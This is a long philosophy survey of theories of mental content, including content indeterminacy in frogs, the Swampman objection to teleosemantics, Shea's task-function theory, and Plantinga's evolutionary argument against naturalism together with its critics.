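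Bergman thinks that we should stop looking for a single correct content, at least for simple animals. The argument develops a suggestion that Papineau made in 1998. Philosophers disagree about what the frog's state represents, so they have no agreed answer to test their theories against. Yet nobody thinks that it represents pellets or distant helicopters. The proposals all lie on the ladder from the retina to food, and Bergman takes this to be what we would expect if the state had several contents, all of them on the ladder.

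On this view, the frog's state has more than one content, and each explains something different. *Insect* explains why it makes sense for the frog to snap, and *speck* explains which things it can tell apart. If the frog snaps at a pellet, it is right that there is a speck and wrong that there is an insect. We lose no information by not choosing between the two contents, since we can still state every fact about what triggers the frog's state and what made it useful.

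Disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence that there is no single answer, because they disagree about most things. But Bergman also gives a reason why this disagreement is unlikely to end. Some of us expect content to make sense of behaviour, and others expect it to match what an animal can discriminate. The same content usually meets both expectations well enough in people, but not in frogs.

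A more serious worry is that truth seems to be all or nothing, while a state with several contents can be partly correct. Bergman suggests that a representation can perhaps be correct without being true, but accepts that we would then still need to explain how we can call a sentence simply true. Bergman's 2021 paper relied on an analogy with vague words such as "bald", which are useful although they have no sharp boundary. The 2024 paper concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. The analogy still shows that a representation can be useful without having one exact content, but it is no longer much of a model for how the frog's state works.

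Indeterminacy would be harder to accept if it spread to human beliefs. Bergman argues that it needn't, because beliefs take part in inference and the frog's state doesn't. This is plausible for the choice between descriptions such as "fly" and "food". A frog does the same thing whichever way we describe its target, but someone who finds a fly in their soup can believe that it is a fly without believing that it is food.

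## History as the source of content: Swampman, learning and Shea's theory

On the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Neander, what a frog's brain states represent depends partly on what happened to the frog's ancestors. So two physically identical frogs could differ in what their states represent if one of them had no ancestors. Donald Davidson told the best-known story of this kind, about a person, in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp near Davidson, reducing his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But in the passage that opens Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996), Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that he doesn't see how Swampman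 could have any thoughts.

Davidson's own theory of content relied on history but not on selection. Teleosemantics does rely on selection, and it reaches the same conclusion about Swampman. Nothing selected his eyes for seeing, so they have no selected-effects function, and his brain states have no content. Many people find this incredible. In *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, Papineau (2022) describes the worry that representation surely depends only on how a cognitive system is now, not on where it came from.

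Some of Swampman's apparent thoughts are problematic on almost any theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he can't remember his past life, because he hasn't had one, and can't be right that he is going home to his wife, because the house and the wife are Davidson's. Simpler states, such as seeing a cup on the table in front of him, are the difficult cases. Teleosemantics implies that even this visual state is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

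### Three replies

One reply is to accept the result. Dretske defended it by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of an old Toyota Tercel, perfect except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the copy's gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might at first want to call it broken. If our first reaction is wrong about the car, it may be wrong about Swampman too.

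Millikan and Neander add that a theory of content describes the real nature of thought, which may not be obvious to us. Many philosophers agree that a liquid that looked and behaved like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water, even if people who knew no chemistry would call it that. Similarly, what goes on in Swampman might look like thought without being thought. This explains how our intuitions could mislead us, but we still need a reason to think that the hidden nature of thought is historical. Millikan's reason is that human beings are a historical kind, since animals belong to a species by descent. She concludes that Swampman isn't human, so what we know about humans would apply to him only by accident. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that humans also belong to kinds that have nothing to do with descent. If Swampman walked off a cliff, he would fall just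 as a human would, and that would be no accident. Millikan has to explain why psychology depends on descent when falling doesn't.

Consciousness makes it harder to accept that Swampman's states have no content. If what someone experiences depends only on the present state of their body, then Swampman has a sensation of red when he first looks at a tomato, and presumably it seems to him that he is seeing something red. But this seeming apparently has content. Dretske avoided the problem by holding that consciousness depends on content, so Swampman has neither. Anyone who finds that implausible must say either that Swampman has the sensation without anything seeming red to him, or that this seeming can't be true or false in the usual sense.

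Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, replies that the story is "not even the start of an objection", because teleosemantics is a scientific reduction that identifies what unifies our everyday notion of representation in the actual world. If swamp creatures were common, something else might unify it, but there aren't any. Papineau concedes that we could also explain behaviour by present properties that Swampman shares with us, but thinks we would gain nothing by doing so. Shea thinks this concedes too much, because if the two kinds of explanation are equally good, the absence of swamp creatures is a weak reason to prefer the historical one. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, also argues that defenders of teleosemantics can't dismiss the objection as fiction, because a similar objection can be made without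 fictitious creatures.

The remaining reply is to drop the requirement that functions depend on history. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014), Nanay proposes basing teleosemantics on a different notion of function and restricting what the theory covers. On this notion, roughly, a trait's functions are the effects that would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would help him survive, so they have functions from the start.

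Shea has two objections to functions of this sort. First, almost anything an animal does would help it in some circumstances. Tripping, for example, would be useful if a branch were about to fall on the path ahead. To exclude such cases, we have to say which circumstances count. The obvious candidates are the ones the animal's ancestors lived in, but then functions depend on history again. Second, a benefit an animal hasn't yet received can't explain why it behaves as it does. A defender could answer that functions don't have to explain this, but the first objection would remain.

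### Functions that arise within a lifetime

Swampman will soon have a history of his own, so if a theory lets functions come from learning, he could acquire some by the end of his first day.

Millikan's theory already gives learned states functions, but it derives them from the evolved function of the mechanism that did the learning. This works well when that function is specific. Babies have a mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces, so when a baby learns a new face, the resulting state has the function of tracking that person. The approach works badly for a general mechanism such as classical conditioning, by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. Shea points out that the evolved function of conditioning is only to track something useful, which doesn't determine what a particular new association is supposed to track.

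Feedback can supply a more specific function. If a parent smiles when a child claps, the child claps more often and learns not to do it at dinner. The child now claps because it makes the parent smile, whatever evolution selected the child's brain to do. Dretske's bird acquired a function in much the same way when rewards taught it to peck at a red spot.

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) extends the idea to processes without any reward. He argues that a trait's function is whatever it did that helped its bearer either to reproduce more than others in the same population or to last when they did not. The second option covers connections between neurons, which don't have offspring. If several connections compete and the brain keeps one because of what it does, doing that is the connection's function, just as pumping blood is the heart's.

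This frees teleosemantics from depending entirely on evolution, but it may not explain the content of beliefs. Someone who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia believes it at once, and it isn't clear that anything was selected from a set of competitors. Even where learning is a kind of selection, it may select a habit or a connection rather than a belief with a particular content.

### Shea's task functions

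Shea's 2018 theory, which he calls varitel semantics, includes learned functions from the beginning. It covers unconscious states such as those that guide a reaching hand, and leaves beliefs and conscious experiences aside. Its first component is the notion of a task function. An outcome F is a task function of a system if

1. the system produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and succeeds in doing so in a range of relevant conditions; and
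2. F's past effects have systematically stabilised it, through natural selection, through learning, or by helping the individual organism to survive.

Deliberate design can take the place of the second condition, but a function that comes from design depends on the designer's thoughts, so it can't explain where content originally comes from. This leaves open whether gradient descent counts as a stabilising process.

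Reaching for an object meets both conditions. If experimenters move a target during a person's rapid eye movement, the person may not notice, but their hand still corrects its course and reaches the target. If the person puts on prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees, they miss at first by nearly that much. After some practice they hit the target again, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the opposite direction. So people can touch the target from many starting points and despite interference, and feedback maintains this ability.

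Shea uses swamp monkeys to show why the first condition isn't enough. Lightning creates two macaques. One reliably grasps any grape it sees, and the other just as reliably grasps 15 degrees to the right of it. If success were whatever an animal robustly does, both would be succeeding, and an injury that turned the first monkey into the second would only give it a new way to succeed. In Shea's view, neither monkey gets anything right or wrong when it is created. But once the first has eaten some grapes, grasping them has helped keep it alive and reinforced the habit, so from then on a miss is a failure. Shea therefore accepts that a swamp system has no content at first, but thinks it acquires content quickly. A theory that recognised only evolved functions would deny it content however long it lived.

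This is more plausible than permanently denying Swampman content, though partly because Shea has narrowed the question. He allows that, for reasons his theory doesn't cover, a swamp human might immediately have contentful thoughts or experiences, which are the states Davidson's story was about.

The three ways of stabilising an outcome can also conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres has acquired a task function by learning, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or its offspring. In some spiders, natural selection has favoured males that approach females even though the females will eat them after mating. Shea accepts both as task functions but regards them as marginal. In the typical case, such as a bird finding food it has hidden, all three processes favour the same outcome. When Robert Rupert objected that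 animals produce many outputs that we wouldn't explain by correct representation, Shea replied that task functions distinguish the outputs that can count as successes. He offers this as a hypothesis about explanation in cognitive science, where robust outcomes, a history that stabilised them and internal states that track the world tend to occur together.

### Exploited correlations

The theory's second component is a relation between internal states and the world that the system exploits in performing its tasks. Shea illustrates it with a small robot that moves along a line with a power source at one point. The robot has four internal quantities. One, r, varies with the robot's position, and another, t, with the position of the power source. The robot subtracts them to get a third, δ = t − r, and uses δ to set the fourth, which controls its speed. At first t changes at random, but when the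 robot happens to reach the power source and recharge, t keeps its current value. Reaching the source is then a task function, which this simple kind of learning has stabilised.

Suppose the source is at 10. If the robot starts at 4, δ is 6, so it moves forward, slows down as δ shrinks and stops at 10. If someone pushes it to 13, δ is −3 and it moves back to 10. Suppose a fault then makes r read 3 too high. When the robot is at 7, r is 10 and δ is 0, so the robot stops short of the source. The natural explanation is that r misrepresented where the robot was.

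An internal state carries information that a system can exploit, in Shea's sense, if it raises the probability of some condition throughout a region, or lowers it throughout, and does so for a single underlying reason. This is as undemanding as the graded measures that Scarantino and others proposed, and any state will carry a great deal of such information. Shea selects from it as follows:

R represents C if R's correlation with C plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions.

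A correlation's role is mediated if the explanation also has to mention a further correlation. For example, the robot's r correlates with the activity of its position sensor, but this helps to explain how the robot finds the power source only because the sensor's activity correlates with position. The correlation between r and position helps to explain the robot's success without a further correlation, so r represents position.

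Shea can accept Roche and Sober's proof about the fly and the retina without giving up his theory, because he doesn't assign content by the strongest correlation. The pattern on the retina explains how the frog catches flies only because the pattern correlates with flies.

### The rat's map

Some systems exploit relations among their internal states as well. Place cells, which are neurons in the rat's hippocampus, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. In a square arena, one cell may fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. Each cell's firing thus correlates with a location. As the rat explores, the cells also develop links, so that cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another.

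When the rat is resting or about to move, the cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken before. The sequences that fire before it moves often lead to a place where it has found food or seen someone put food. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat runs through several sequences and follows the shortest, though the search probably happens across all the cells at once. This is a good way to choose a route because a short sequence of cells corresponds to a short route on the ground.

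In Shea's terms, there is a structural correspondence between the cells and the places. If f assigns each cell to its place, then for any two cells v₁ and v₂,

v₁ and v₂ activate each other if and only if f(v₁) is near f(v₂).

Such correspondences are easy to find, as Godfrey-Smith objected to Millikan. The pebbles on a London parade ground correspond to the towns and rivers of India under some mapping, but the British still had to survey India to get a usable map. Shea therefore requires that later processing be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's tasks. If the correspondence then plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs those tasks, it fixes content. The rat meets these conditions, so when two place cells activate each other, they represent that two places are close together.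 Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks for the same kind of evidence that a correspondence is used before we credit language models with representing the world.

The requirement of use excludes some familiar cases, such as bee dances. The dances correspond neatly to directions, but a bee that follows one responds to that dance alone and doesn't compare it with others, so the dance has its content only through correlation. In the rat, each cell's link to a place also depends on correlation. But Shea imagines adding a cell that has never fired at any place and connecting it to the others. The new cell would represent a place because of its connections, and correlation couldn't explain that.

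Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that systems like the rat's map are a distinctive and paradigmatic kind of representation because, unlike mere detectors, they exploit a correspondence. Shea's account of content doesn't depend on structuralism, because an exploited correlation is enough for content.

Shea's theory thus combines the indicator theories' idea that a representation must carry information or otherwise correspond to the world with the teleosemantic idea that past success determines which of these relations matter. It doesn't need a separate consumer for each representation, which helps with the rat, because a place cell that fires while the rat rests affects behaviour only together with many others. It also deals with Shea's earlier worry that explaining success by truth might be circular. The match between r and the robot's position is a separate fact from the robot's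 reaching the power source, and helps to explain it.

### How much remains open

Exploitation doesn't always single out one content. In the robot's world, the power source is also the only place worth reaching, and t correlates equally well with both. The frog's cell correlates with flies, flying nutritious objects and small dark moving things.

Shea excludes some of these candidates. Small dark things explain the frog's success only indirectly, because they tend to be food. "Something worth eating" is too general, because the frog has other mechanisms for catching other prey, and giving them all the same content would hide how they differ. "A fly somewhere nearby" is too vague, because different cells send the tongue to different places, so each cell represents a fly at a particular location. A list such as "species one or species two or species three" is a poor candidate because causal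 explanations don't usually use arbitrary lists. This leaves "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and Shea is content to say that the cell represents something "flyish".

Neander could object to the first step. Frogs also robustly catch small dark things, and the cell's correlation with small dark things explains that directly. Shea has to answer that catching them stabilised the behaviour only when they were food. He also argues that Neander's contents explain failure badly. If a toad moves somewhere full of small dark things that aren't prey, it will do badly, but on Neander's view its visual states are accurate, so misrepresentation can't explain the failure. This is a good reason to prefer Shea's contents if content is meant to explain success and failure. The argument has less force if content is meant to explain how toads pick out their prey, as Neander wanted. Shea's exclusions also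 depend heavily on what makes a causal explanation good, and he offers no general theory of that.

Shea has a principled reason to expect less indeterminacy in more complex systems, since the contents of their parts have to fit together. One of his examples is a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges either the colour or the movement of a display of dots, depending on the context. One of its states might represent either that most of the dots are red or that the display is predominantly red. Another might represent that the reward depends either on the colour of most of the dots or on the predominant colour. These give four combinations, but only two make sense of the system's choices, because both states have to concern the same property. The theory doesn't decide between those two. Shea expects human concepts to have more definite contents, because we combine them with one another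 and use them for many different purposes, but he doesn't claim to explain how they get those contents.

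## Plantinga's argument that evolution gives no reason to trust beliefs

Teleosemantic theories explain content by past success, and in most of their examples success goes with accuracy. Looking up at an eagle call helped monkeys when there was an eagle. Human beliefs are presumably similar, since true beliefs are better guides to the world than false ones. *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (Boudry and Vlerick, 2014) describes this as common sense. Plantinga argues that people who believe in evolution but not in God aren't entitled to assume this, and so have no good reason to trust any of their beliefs.

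The argument isn't an objection to evolution itself, which Plantinga thinks God could have guided so as to give people reliable minds. It is an objection to combining evolution with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. N is naturalism. E is the claim that our cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reason, arose in the way current evolutionary theory describes. R is the claim that these faculties are reliable, so that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, argues roughly as follows:

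1. P(R | N&E), the probability of R given N and E, is either low or inscrutable, meaning that we can't say what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N&E and sees that step 1 is true has a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for every belief that the person's faculties produce, including N&E.
4. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept N&E.

If the argument works, it shows that accepting N&E is irrational, but N&E could still be true.

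### The saboteur's thermometer

A defeater for a belief is another belief you acquire that makes it irrational to keep holding the first. Plantinga imagines that you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of the instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely it is that yours works. It reads 30°F outside your window, and you have no other information about the temperature. You shouldn't believe that it is 30°F outside, although it may well be. What you learned about the factory is a defeater even though you don't know that your thermometer is unlikely to work, which is why step 1 includes the word "inscrutable".

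You could remove doubt about a real thermometer by checking it against another one. Plantinga thinks a naturalist can't do anything similar for R. If a laboratory tested your cognitive faculties, you would have to trust the eyes, memory and reasoning you doubt in order to learn the result. Plantinga quotes Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by taking his own word for it.

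The comparison with the factory is fair only if evolution is a poor source of reliable faculties. A naturalist may say that it is a good one, because animals whose faculties misled them left fewer descendants. Much of the debate is therefore about step 1.

### Paul and the tiger

Natural selection acts on animals' behavior, and on their beliefs only if those beliefs affect behavior. Patricia Churchland wrote in 1987 that the main job of a nervous system is to get the body parts where they should be, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." Plantinga sees the same idea in an 1881 letter in which Darwin wondered whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, though Darwin was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions.

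In his 1993 book *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga argued that false beliefs could produce the right behaviour if they came with suitable desires. In his example, a hungry tiger approaches Paul, a prehistoric hominid, who needs to run. Paul might run because he wants to live and believes the tiger is dangerous. But he might instead want a tiger to eat him, think that this one probably won't, and run off to look for one that is more likely to. Or he might want to pet the tiger and believe that the best way to do so is to run away from it.

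These combinations save Paul only by luck. Fábiková (2021), in *Adaptivity and Truth*, points out that once Paul no longer wants to pet the tiger, his belief stops helping him. Plantinga saw that he needed more systematic errors, so he also imagined that Paul thinks every plant and animal is a witch. Paul believes "that witch is dangerous" of the tiger and "that witch is good to eat" of a berry. All such beliefs are false if there are no witches, but Paul behaves just as he would without the mistake.

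Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that selection can only act on traits that arise. Zebras run from lions rather than shoot them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Similarly, being able to imagine a population of witch-believers doesn't show that our ancestors included any. This reply seems right. Another weakness of the example is that Paul still distinguishes dangerous things from edible ones, so his mind seems mostly sound apart from one very bad theory.

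Despite such examples, in 1993 Plantinga put the probability of R at somewhat more than one half if the content of beliefs causes behaviour and the behaviour is adaptive. He later allowed 0.9 for the sake of argument. His case for a low probability came to depend on the possibility that content doesn't cause behaviour at all.

### Semantic epiphenomenalism

Semantic epiphenomenalism is the view that beliefs cause behaviour, but not by virtue of their content. Similarly, if someone reads a poem so loudly that a glass breaks, the sounds have a meaning, but they would have broken the glass even if they had meant something else.

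Plantinga thinks naturalists will find it hard to avoid the view that a belief's content has no effect on behaviour, because nearly all of them are materialists about people. For a materialist, a belief is something like a group of connected neurons. It has a content as well as neurophysiological properties, such as how fast the neurons fire and how they connect to one another and to muscles. The neurophysiological properties seem to be enough to explain why the muscles contract. If the belief had a different content but the same neurons fired in the same way, it seems that the person would still have moved in the same way. If so, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if faculties that evolved to produce useful behaviour also produced mostly true beliefs.

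Plantinga then estimates P(R | N&E) for imaginary creatures much like us, so as not to assume anything about our own minds. Let C be the claim that the content of their beliefs helps to cause their behaviour. Then

P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C) × P(C | N&E) + P(R | N&E&not-C) × P(not-C | N&E).

Plantinga gives content a 0.7 chance of being causally idle. He puts the probability of R at 0.2 if content is idle and 0.9 if it isn't, so the overall probability of R is (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.41. He calls assigning exact numbers laughable, but thinks rough estimates are enough. The first three rows below use figures from the same essay, and the fourth uses figures from his 2011 paper on content. The last row shows what happens if content is very unlikely to be idle.

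| Chance that content is idle | P(R) if content is efficacious | P(R) if content is idle | P(R \| N&E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

Plantinga offers the second and third rows as evidence that other estimates wouldn't change the result much. But he counts a probability as low if it is below one half, and the result in the third row is above one half. With his other figures fixed, P(R | N&E) passes one half once the chance that content is efficacious reaches about 0.43. Raising the 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.03 to P(R | N&E), so the result depends mainly on how likely content is to be efficacious.

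Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, points out that most people find it obvious that their beliefs affect what they do. They therefore won't assign a low value to P(R | N&E), so they have no defeater. Plantinga could answer that the relevant probability is conditional on N&E, and that materialism leaves no obvious way for content to affect behaviour. But Fábiková objects that the current lack of a materialist explanation doesn't show that content would have no effect on behaviour in a materialist world. This objection seems right, and it makes 0.7 look too confident. Plantinga can still claim that the probability is inscrutable.

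### Efficacious content that needn't be true

Reductive materialists can reject semantic epiphenomenalism because they hold that having a certain content just is having a certain combination of neurophysiological properties, perhaps together with some properties of the environment. The neurons therefore couldn't have had the same relevant properties and a different content. If those properties cause behaviour, so does the content.

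Plantinga accepts this but thinks it doesn't help, because the truth of the content may still be irrelevant. In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism*, a 2007 reply to Paul Draper, he imagines that the first creature with a belief was an early member of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Some neural property of the worm makes it move in a useful way and also gives it a belief with a certain content. The property is adaptive because of the movement. According to Plantinga, the property would be just as adaptive if the belief were false, so we have no reason to think the belief was true. He says the same of every later belief, and of theories on which neural properties produce content without being identical to it.

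This version of the argument makes a stronger claim than the calculation that gave 0.41. In that calculation, R had a probability of 0.9 if the content of beliefs affects behavior. If this version is right, R can be improbable even when content affects behavior, so a naturalist gains little by rejecting semantic epiphenomenalism.

The new calculation assumes that each belief has a probability of one half of being true. If a creature has 100 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is then less than one in a million. For 1,000 beliefs it is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. These probabilities are so small because, over many independent beliefs, the proportion that are true tends to be close to the probability that each one is true. The result therefore depends on the assumed probability of one half. If it were 0.9, at least three quarters of the beliefs would almost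 certainly be true.

### Indicators and beliefs

Draper had objected that false beliefs would get animals killed, as when someone mistakes an alligator in the bathtub for a mermaid. Plantinga replies that getting out of the tub requires the right signals to the muscles, and that accurate indicators can supply these. A frog, for example, has neural structures that vary with the path of a passing fly and guide its tongue. The human body has structures that register blood pressure and salt concentration, usually without anyone having a belief about either. So a creature might leap out of the tub because its indicators correctly registered the alligator, while believing it was sitting under a tree eating mangoes.

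The distinction between indicators and beliefs is central to Plantinga's 2011 book *Where the Conflict Really Lies*. Indicators can be accurate or inaccurate, but only beliefs depict the world as being a certain way and are true or false. In a paper from the same year, he adds that bacteria have indicators but presumably no beliefs, and that a thermostat doesn't believe that the room is at any particular temperature. We can say that such states have content if we like, but it isn't belief content. Survival is good evidence that a species has accurate indicators, but on Plantinga's view it isn't evidence that its members' beliefs are true, or even that they are about the same things as the indicators.

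Dreams are Plantinga's best example of beliefs that have little to do with a person's surroundings. Someone asleep in bed may believe they are climbing a rock face in Yosemite, and the neural state behind that belief may still be useful.

The distinction between indicators and beliefs is plausible, and Stich drew a similar one between beliefs and the states that measure the shift between the images in our two eyes. But the fact that indicators can exist without beliefs doesn't show that beliefs could be about anything at all. Fábiková asks what evolutionary principles could explain why a creature facing an alligator would have a belief about mangoes. An evil demon might attach thoughts to brain states at random, but naturalists can't appeal to one because they don't believe in demons. Plantinga would reply that God might have chosen laws that link useful brain states to true beliefs, while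 naturalists have given no reason to expect such laws. Teleosemanticists think they have a reason, because on their theories a belief's content depends on the conditions in which behaviour based on it succeeded.

### Objections to the probabilities

Plantinga's 1993 book also contained a "preliminary argument" that N&E is probably false, given that R is true. Fitelson and Sober found that its assumptions could contradict one another. The argument put P(R) close to 1, treated N&E and traditional theism as the only significant alternatives, and gave them comparable probabilities. If each has a probability of about 0.5 and P(R | N&E) is 0.2, P(R) can't be more than 0.6. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded that the preliminary argument confused the probability of R on its own with its probability given our background knowledge. He maintained that the main argument was unaffected,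 and replied to four of Fitelson and Sober's points about it.

One of Fitelson and Sober's criticisms is that "true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones" doesn't follow from "selection acts only on behaviour". A barometer helps us predict rain, even though its reading adds no information once we know that a storm is coming. Similarly, true beliefs can be more likely to evolve than false ones, even if their truth makes no further difference once we know that they produce adaptive behaviour. Suppose that there are equal numbers of true and false beliefs to begin with, and that true beliefs produce adaptive behaviour 80% of the time and false beliefs 20% of the time. If only the beliefs behind adaptive behaviour survive, 80% of the survivors will be true. Plantinga needs to deny any such correlation between truth and adaptive behaviour.

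The assumption that beliefs are independent is also doubtful, because beliefs from the same faculty tend to be right or wrong together. If all of a creature's beliefs were true together or false together, the probability of R would be one half instead of below 10⁻⁵⁸. Plantinga replies that even with maximum dependence it couldn't be more than one half, which he thinks is low enough for a defeater. It could actually be as high as two thirds. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that exactly three quarters of the beliefs are true, just enough for R, and a one-third chance that none are. A belief picked at random then has a ⅔ × ¾ = ½ probability of being true. This correction doesn't help the naturalist much, since few people would rely on a thermometer with a one-in-three chance of being useless.

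Plantinga's reason for giving each belief a probability of one half matters more. He says we have no more ground for expecting truth than falsehood. This looks like the principle of indifference, under which we should give equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. Fitelson and Sober object that nobody has stated a consistent version of the principle. Neels adds that it fits badly with Plantinga's own view that someone can rationally believe in God without inferring it from anything else. The principle would seem to limit such a person to a probability of at most one half that God exists. A naturalist could likewise rationally believe, without inferring it from anything else, that our beliefs guide us successfully.

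Fitelson and Sober also deny that an inscrutable probability is a reason for doubt. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but this is no reason to doubt special relativity. The thermometer example suggests a reply. Plantinga holds that the origin of our faculties is among the most important facts for judging whether they are reliable, whereas nobody thinks the flight of birds is relevant to relativity in this way.

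They object to step 3 on the grounds that we can doubt whether 90% of our beliefs are true without doubting whether at least half of them are. Plantinga holds that a defeater for the reliability of your faculties is also a defeater for any belief you think they produced. This claim is easier to defend in the later version of the argument, which gives each belief only an even chance of being true.

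### Adding another premise

A low probability doesn't always give someone a defeater, because they may have other evidence. A given resident of Cleveland is unlikely to be exactly 40, but this is no reason to doubt that Sam, who lives there, is 40 if his wife has told me that he is. Plantinga calls my belief that she told me this a defeater-deflector, because it prevents the low probability from becoming a defeater. Richard Otte raised the general difficulty that further evidence might make R probable even if N&E alone doesn't. We therefore need to know which further beliefs a naturalist may use.

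Carl Ginet suggested that naturalists could add R to N&E, since it seems to be in our nature to believe it. P(R | N&E&R) is 1, so the problem would disappear. Plantinga replies that a theist could then answer any argument from evil by adding that God exists, and no probabilistic argument would ever give anyone a reason for doubt. He also excludes premises that effectively assume R, such as "if naturalism is true, our faculties are reliable". This is a good reply to Ginet, but it doesn't settle whether naturalists can add premises that support R less directly, and Plantinga admits that he has no exact rule. He does allow them to add theories about the nature of belief, but he argues that neither reductive materialism nor the theories of Dretske and Millikan make R probable enough.

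### The necessity of God, and a narrower argument

Neels raises a technical problem that affects Plantinga more than it affects naturalists. Plantinga prefers to treat the probabilities as objective, but he also thinks that God exists necessarily. If so, the objective probability of N is 0, and so is that of N&E. P(R | N&E) is then undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of N&E. Neels suggests restating step 1 without probabilities, as the claim that if N&E were true, our faculties would be unreliable.

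Plantinga's 2011 book also suggests a more modest argument about metaphysical beliefs alone. Neels thinks this argument is more promising, and uses work by Christopher Stephens to explain why. An animal that too readily believes mushrooms are safe may poison itself, and one that is too sceptical may go hungry, so selection favours accurate beliefs about mushrooms. There is no similar pressure on beliefs about whether a tiger is wholly present at each moment or, as some philosophers think, stretched out through time. Naturalism is also a metaphysical belief, so the narrower argument could still give naturalists a reason to doubt it.

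Fitelson and Sober accept that evolution may have made us less reliable about theoretical matters than about practical ones, and take this as a reason for humility. But they point out that the same methods may work in both areas. Inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" may be as useful for avoiding tigers as for doing quantum physics.

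## Whether a theory of content answers Plantinga

Plantinga lets naturalists add a theory about the nature of belief to N&E. If R is likely given N&E and that theory, they never acquire a reason to distrust their minds. Teleosemantics looks like a promising addition because it explains a belief's content by the conditions in which acting on the belief succeeded.

In the 2011 paper *Content and Natural Selection*, Plantinga sets two requirements for such an addition. It must make R probable, and it must be admissible, which means at least that a reflective naturalist could rationally accept it and that it doesn't simply assume R. He considers indicator theories, functionalism and teleosemantics, and concludes that none of them meets both requirements. His main objection to two of them is that if either were true, nobody could believe in naturalism.

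### Dretske's theory and the belief in naturalism

Dretske's theory does well on the first requirement. A bird's internal state becomes a belief about red spots only if learning recruited it because it indicated red spots. Plantinga grants that R may be quite probable on this theory, and even finds it hard to see how a false belief could arise. (Dretske thought that one could, once the learning was over.)

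Dretske's theory has the same difficulty with the belief that there is no God as it has with 7 + 5 = 12. If naturalism is true, there is no God at any time or place, so no brain state can occur when there is no God and be absent when there is one. No brain state therefore indicates that naturalism is true, so on Dretske's theory nobody believes it. A naturalist who accepts the theory and thinks it through will conclude that there are no naturalists, despite knowing that they are one. Plantinga says that this only moves the irrationality elsewhere.

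The argument applies to far more than naturalism. If nothing ever travels faster than light, then nothing indicates that fact, and Plantinga himself notes that nothing indicates theism. Dretske's theory therefore can't account for every belief, whatever we think about God. But a naturalist could accept it for simple beliefs and hold that people build other beliefs, including naturalism, out of simpler concepts, as they build the thought of a unicorn from the thoughts of a horse and a horn.

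The drawback is that the theory no longer gives any assurance about the beliefs that people build from simpler concepts. Someone whose concepts reliably indicate horses and horns can still believe in unicorns. So the naturalist can have either a tight connection between belief and truth that covers only simple beliefs, or a looser one that covers all beliefs. R requires only that the great bulk of our beliefs be true, and most of our beliefs may be simple ones about cups, doors and other people. The first option could therefore still support R, although it wouldn't support naturalism.

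### Could any state have any content?

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. Plantinga imagines a frog with a single belief, which is caused by a predator's image on its retina and makes the frog flee. As far as he can see, functionalism allows this belief to have the content 2 + 1 = 3. A second belief, which makes the frog flee faster as the predator gets closer, could have the content 2 + 1 = 5. Functionalists could add that a state's content is what it indicates, but then they would share Dretske's difficulty with naturalism.

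According to Cross's *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, the same idea supports Plantinga's recent arguments generally. Plantinga used to describe false beliefs that were at least about tigers, but he now maintains that the content of a state that tracks predators "need not be so much as about that predator". On this view, Cross says, a state that occurs only when a tiger is near, and that makes a person hide or run, might with equal probability be the belief that it is raining or that the European Union's days are numbered. If every proposition is an equally good candidate for the content, we have no reason to expect a true one.

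Most functionalists would deny that the frog could believe that 2 + 1 = 3. On their view, to have that belief is to be in a state with certain effects, such as leading someone who has two apples and picks another to expect three. A state that only makes a frog jump has no such effects. Plantinga is right that the claim "causal role determines content" doesn't by itself specify which roles go with which contents. But his argument also requires a real possibility that roles and contents are matched at random.

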